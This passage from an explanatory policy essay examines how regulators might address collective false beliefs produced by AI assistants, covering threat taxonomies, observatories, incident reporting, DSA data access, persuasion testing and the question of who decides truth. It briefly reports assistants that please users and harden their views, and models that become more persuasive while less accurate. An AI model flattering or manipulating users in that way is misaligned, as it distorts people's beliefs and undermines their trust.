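| AI Act, Article 50 | Single outputs and conversations |
| China's labelling measures, California's AI Transparency Act | Single outputs, including some that move between services |
| US rules on robocalls, fake reviews and bots | Particular kinds of conduct |

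None of these measures makes anyone responsible for beliefs that several services produce together.

### Seven threats to institutions

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by a Toronto-led team (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues), argues that lawmakers and AI researchers both pay too little attention to such combined effects. It describes seven threats and asks whether better alignment, meaning training that makes models behave as intended, would remove them.

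| Threat | Mechanism | Role of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | People who rely on a few similar models frame problems in fewer ways | Current methods contribute |
| Belief reinforcement | Assistants that remember and please their users harden existing views | Current methods contribute |
| Congested bureaucracy | People can send officials more than they can read | Threat persists regardless |
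| Epistemic flood | Producing plausible content is cheaper than checking it | Threat persists regardless |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can properly review decisions made with AI | Better methods help in part |
| Normative centralisation | Governments that buy a model import its developer's values | Current methods contribute |
| Power concentration | Institutions that need citizens' labour less have less reason to respond to them | Threat persists regardless |

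In one of their examples, an agency invites public comments and verifies every commenter's identity. Officials have long treated a detailed, well-argued letter as a sign that its writer cares about the issue. If everyone uses AI to write, a letter's quality no longer shows how much the writer cares, and officials can misjudge what the public wants even though every letter is honest. This distortion differs from the water rumour because the institution ends up with a false belief about the population.

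Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues claim that all seven threats are already visible to some degree, but their evidence is uneven. In their main example of flooded offices, activists sent records requests after the 2020 US election, before language models were in wide use. For belief reinforcement, they cite a study of 900 people in which access to personal data made GPT-4 much more persuasive, but the far larger experiments in *Science* found that tailoring added little. They review the AI Act, a US standard and a Council of Europe treaty, but leave out the DSA, the existing legal framework that best fits their concern.

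They recommend, among other things, simulating how institutions cope with AI-written input, keeping records of decisions and buying models from several suppliers. They also favour citizen panels chosen by lot, because panels that don't take volunteers can't be flooded with fake ones.

### Observatories, reports and tests

Schroeder and colleagues propose an AI Influence Observatory, backed by the United Nations. Platforms and model providers would send it anonymised signs of coordination, and civil-society laboratories would add their own reports. The observatory would issue rapid advisories that rank each incident by confidence in its origin and by likely civic harm, and it would maintain a public database of verified incidents. Delegates from member states would sit on its board in rotation, along with independent technologists and civil-society watchdogs.

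Such a body could see patterns across several platforms, which no single company's risk report can show. But there is no accepted method for estimating civic harm, and some member states run influence operations themselves. The Observatory would also look for operators acting deliberately, so the town's accidental rumour wouldn't appear in its database.

Incident reporting could cover accidents as well, if lawmakers chose a workable trigger. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage or a breach of fundamental rights. The consequences of a false belief are rarely so easy to trace. Reporting every false answer isn't feasible either, because an assistant that answered a billion questions a day and was wrong once in a thousand would produce a million reports daily. A better trigger might be the same serious error reaching many people, such as a false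 safety warning given to 10,000 users. Operators could count these cases, but they would need to keep records of private conversations long enough to do so.

Giving researchers access to data has the firmest legal basis of these proposals. Under Article 40 of the DSA, vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking visitors from news sites. A wider group of researchers can use whatever is publicly accessible on a service. That helps them study Reddit, but it helps much less with ChatGPT, where most answers are private.

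To study the water rumour, researchers would need to know how many people asked about the town's water, what share of them the assistant told it was contaminated, and how that share changed after the utility's notice. They wouldn't need anyone's full conversation. But a legal right of access doesn't guarantee usable data. *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act* (Marsh, 2024) found that researchers' obstacles were more often practical than conceptual. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data.

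Schroeder and colleagues also want developers to test how persuasive a model is before releasing it and to publish the score. The persuasion experiments show that this is feasible, but also that a single score could mislead, because further training could make a model much more persuasive after its test. The most persuasive versions were less accurate, so useful results would include accuracy as well as persuasion. Neither figure would measure how many people use the model or how long its effects last.

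Bos and Bosi argue for filtering AI-generated errors before they reach people, concentrating on the most central points in the network. Their model gives the minimum amount of filtering needed to keep errors from growing. But it measures error as the distance from a known truth, and a regulator won't know the truth about every disputed claim. A mistaken or dishonest filter would also do the most damage at the most central points.

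### Who decides what is true?

A filter that relied on official statements would have suppressed residents' warnings about the water in Flint, Michigan. The city changed its water source in April 2014, and residents soon complained about the colour and smell. Officials insisted for well over a year that the water was safe, until independent researchers showed that it contained dangerous levels of lead. Private companies make similar mistakes. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the virus behind Covid-19 was man-made, and it reversed the policy three months later because the question was still open.

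Some governments suppress claims they know or suspect to be true. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for "false comments" after he warned colleagues about a new virus. In March 2022 Russia made spreading "false information" about its armed forces a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison. China's internet regulator helps enforce both the labelling measures and the country's censorship, so officials can identify critics from the same records that help readers recognise machine-generated content.

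Democracies can also pressure developers over what their models say. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to avoid. Supporters see the order as protection against developers' own bias, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also worry about. But the order makes the government a judge of neutrality, and developers may find it easier to adjust one model for everyone than to keep a separate version for officials.

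In the United States, the constitutional protection of free speech also limits what lawmakers can do. The Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that a statement doesn't lose protection just because it is false. In 2025 a federal judge struck down, on free-speech grounds, a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. European law allows more restrictions, but it protects speech too. The DSA lists freedom of expression and media pluralism among the rights that companies must consider, so a company can also create a systemic risk by removing too much content.

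Another objection is that strict rules would concentrate power in the few companies able to meet them. If all assistants used the same filter, they would also make the same mistakes. If five assistants used separate filters that each wrongly suppressed a true warning 10% of the time, and the errors were independent, all five would suppress the same warning in only one case in 100,000. With a shared filter, all five would suppress it in one case in ten. Real filters would probably share some errors, as models do, but using different filters would still offer some protection.

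Finally, critics can point out that there is little evidence of harm. Nobody has traced a lasting change in a population's beliefs to a model's false answer, and the persuasive effects measured so far mostly fade. The DSA requires assessments to be proportionate to the severity and probability of a risk. Heavy restrictions on what assistants may say would therefore be hard to justify. Duties to measure and disclose are easier to defend because they restrict less and would supply the missing evidence, but they still cost money, which is harder on small companies.

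### Rules about conduct and process

Supporters of regulation reply that many useful rules don't require regulators to decide what is true. After robocalls imitating President Biden reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire in January 2024, the Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant responsible $6 million for disguising the caller's number, which didn't require it to judge the message. Bans on hidden bots and fake followers also avoid judging content, and Schroeder and colleagues want regulators to target the market for such services. The fine against X also covered its paid blue check marks, which suggested that the company had verified an account's owner when it had not.

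This approach still requires someone to tell deceptive coordination from a genuine residents' campaign. Disclosure rules can also raise free-speech problems. In 2024 a US appeals court blocked the part of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and handle categories such as disinformation, because the requirement would probably force companies to speak on controversial subjects.

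Conduct rules also don't address the original water rumour, since nobody in the town misbehaved. A regulator could help there with process rules that require widely used assistants to show which parts of an answer come from sources and which parts the model inferred, and to offer a way to challenge an answer. In Flint, an assistant that followed such rules could have reported the residents' complaints, the officials' assurances and the lack of independent tests, without needing government approval of its conclusion.
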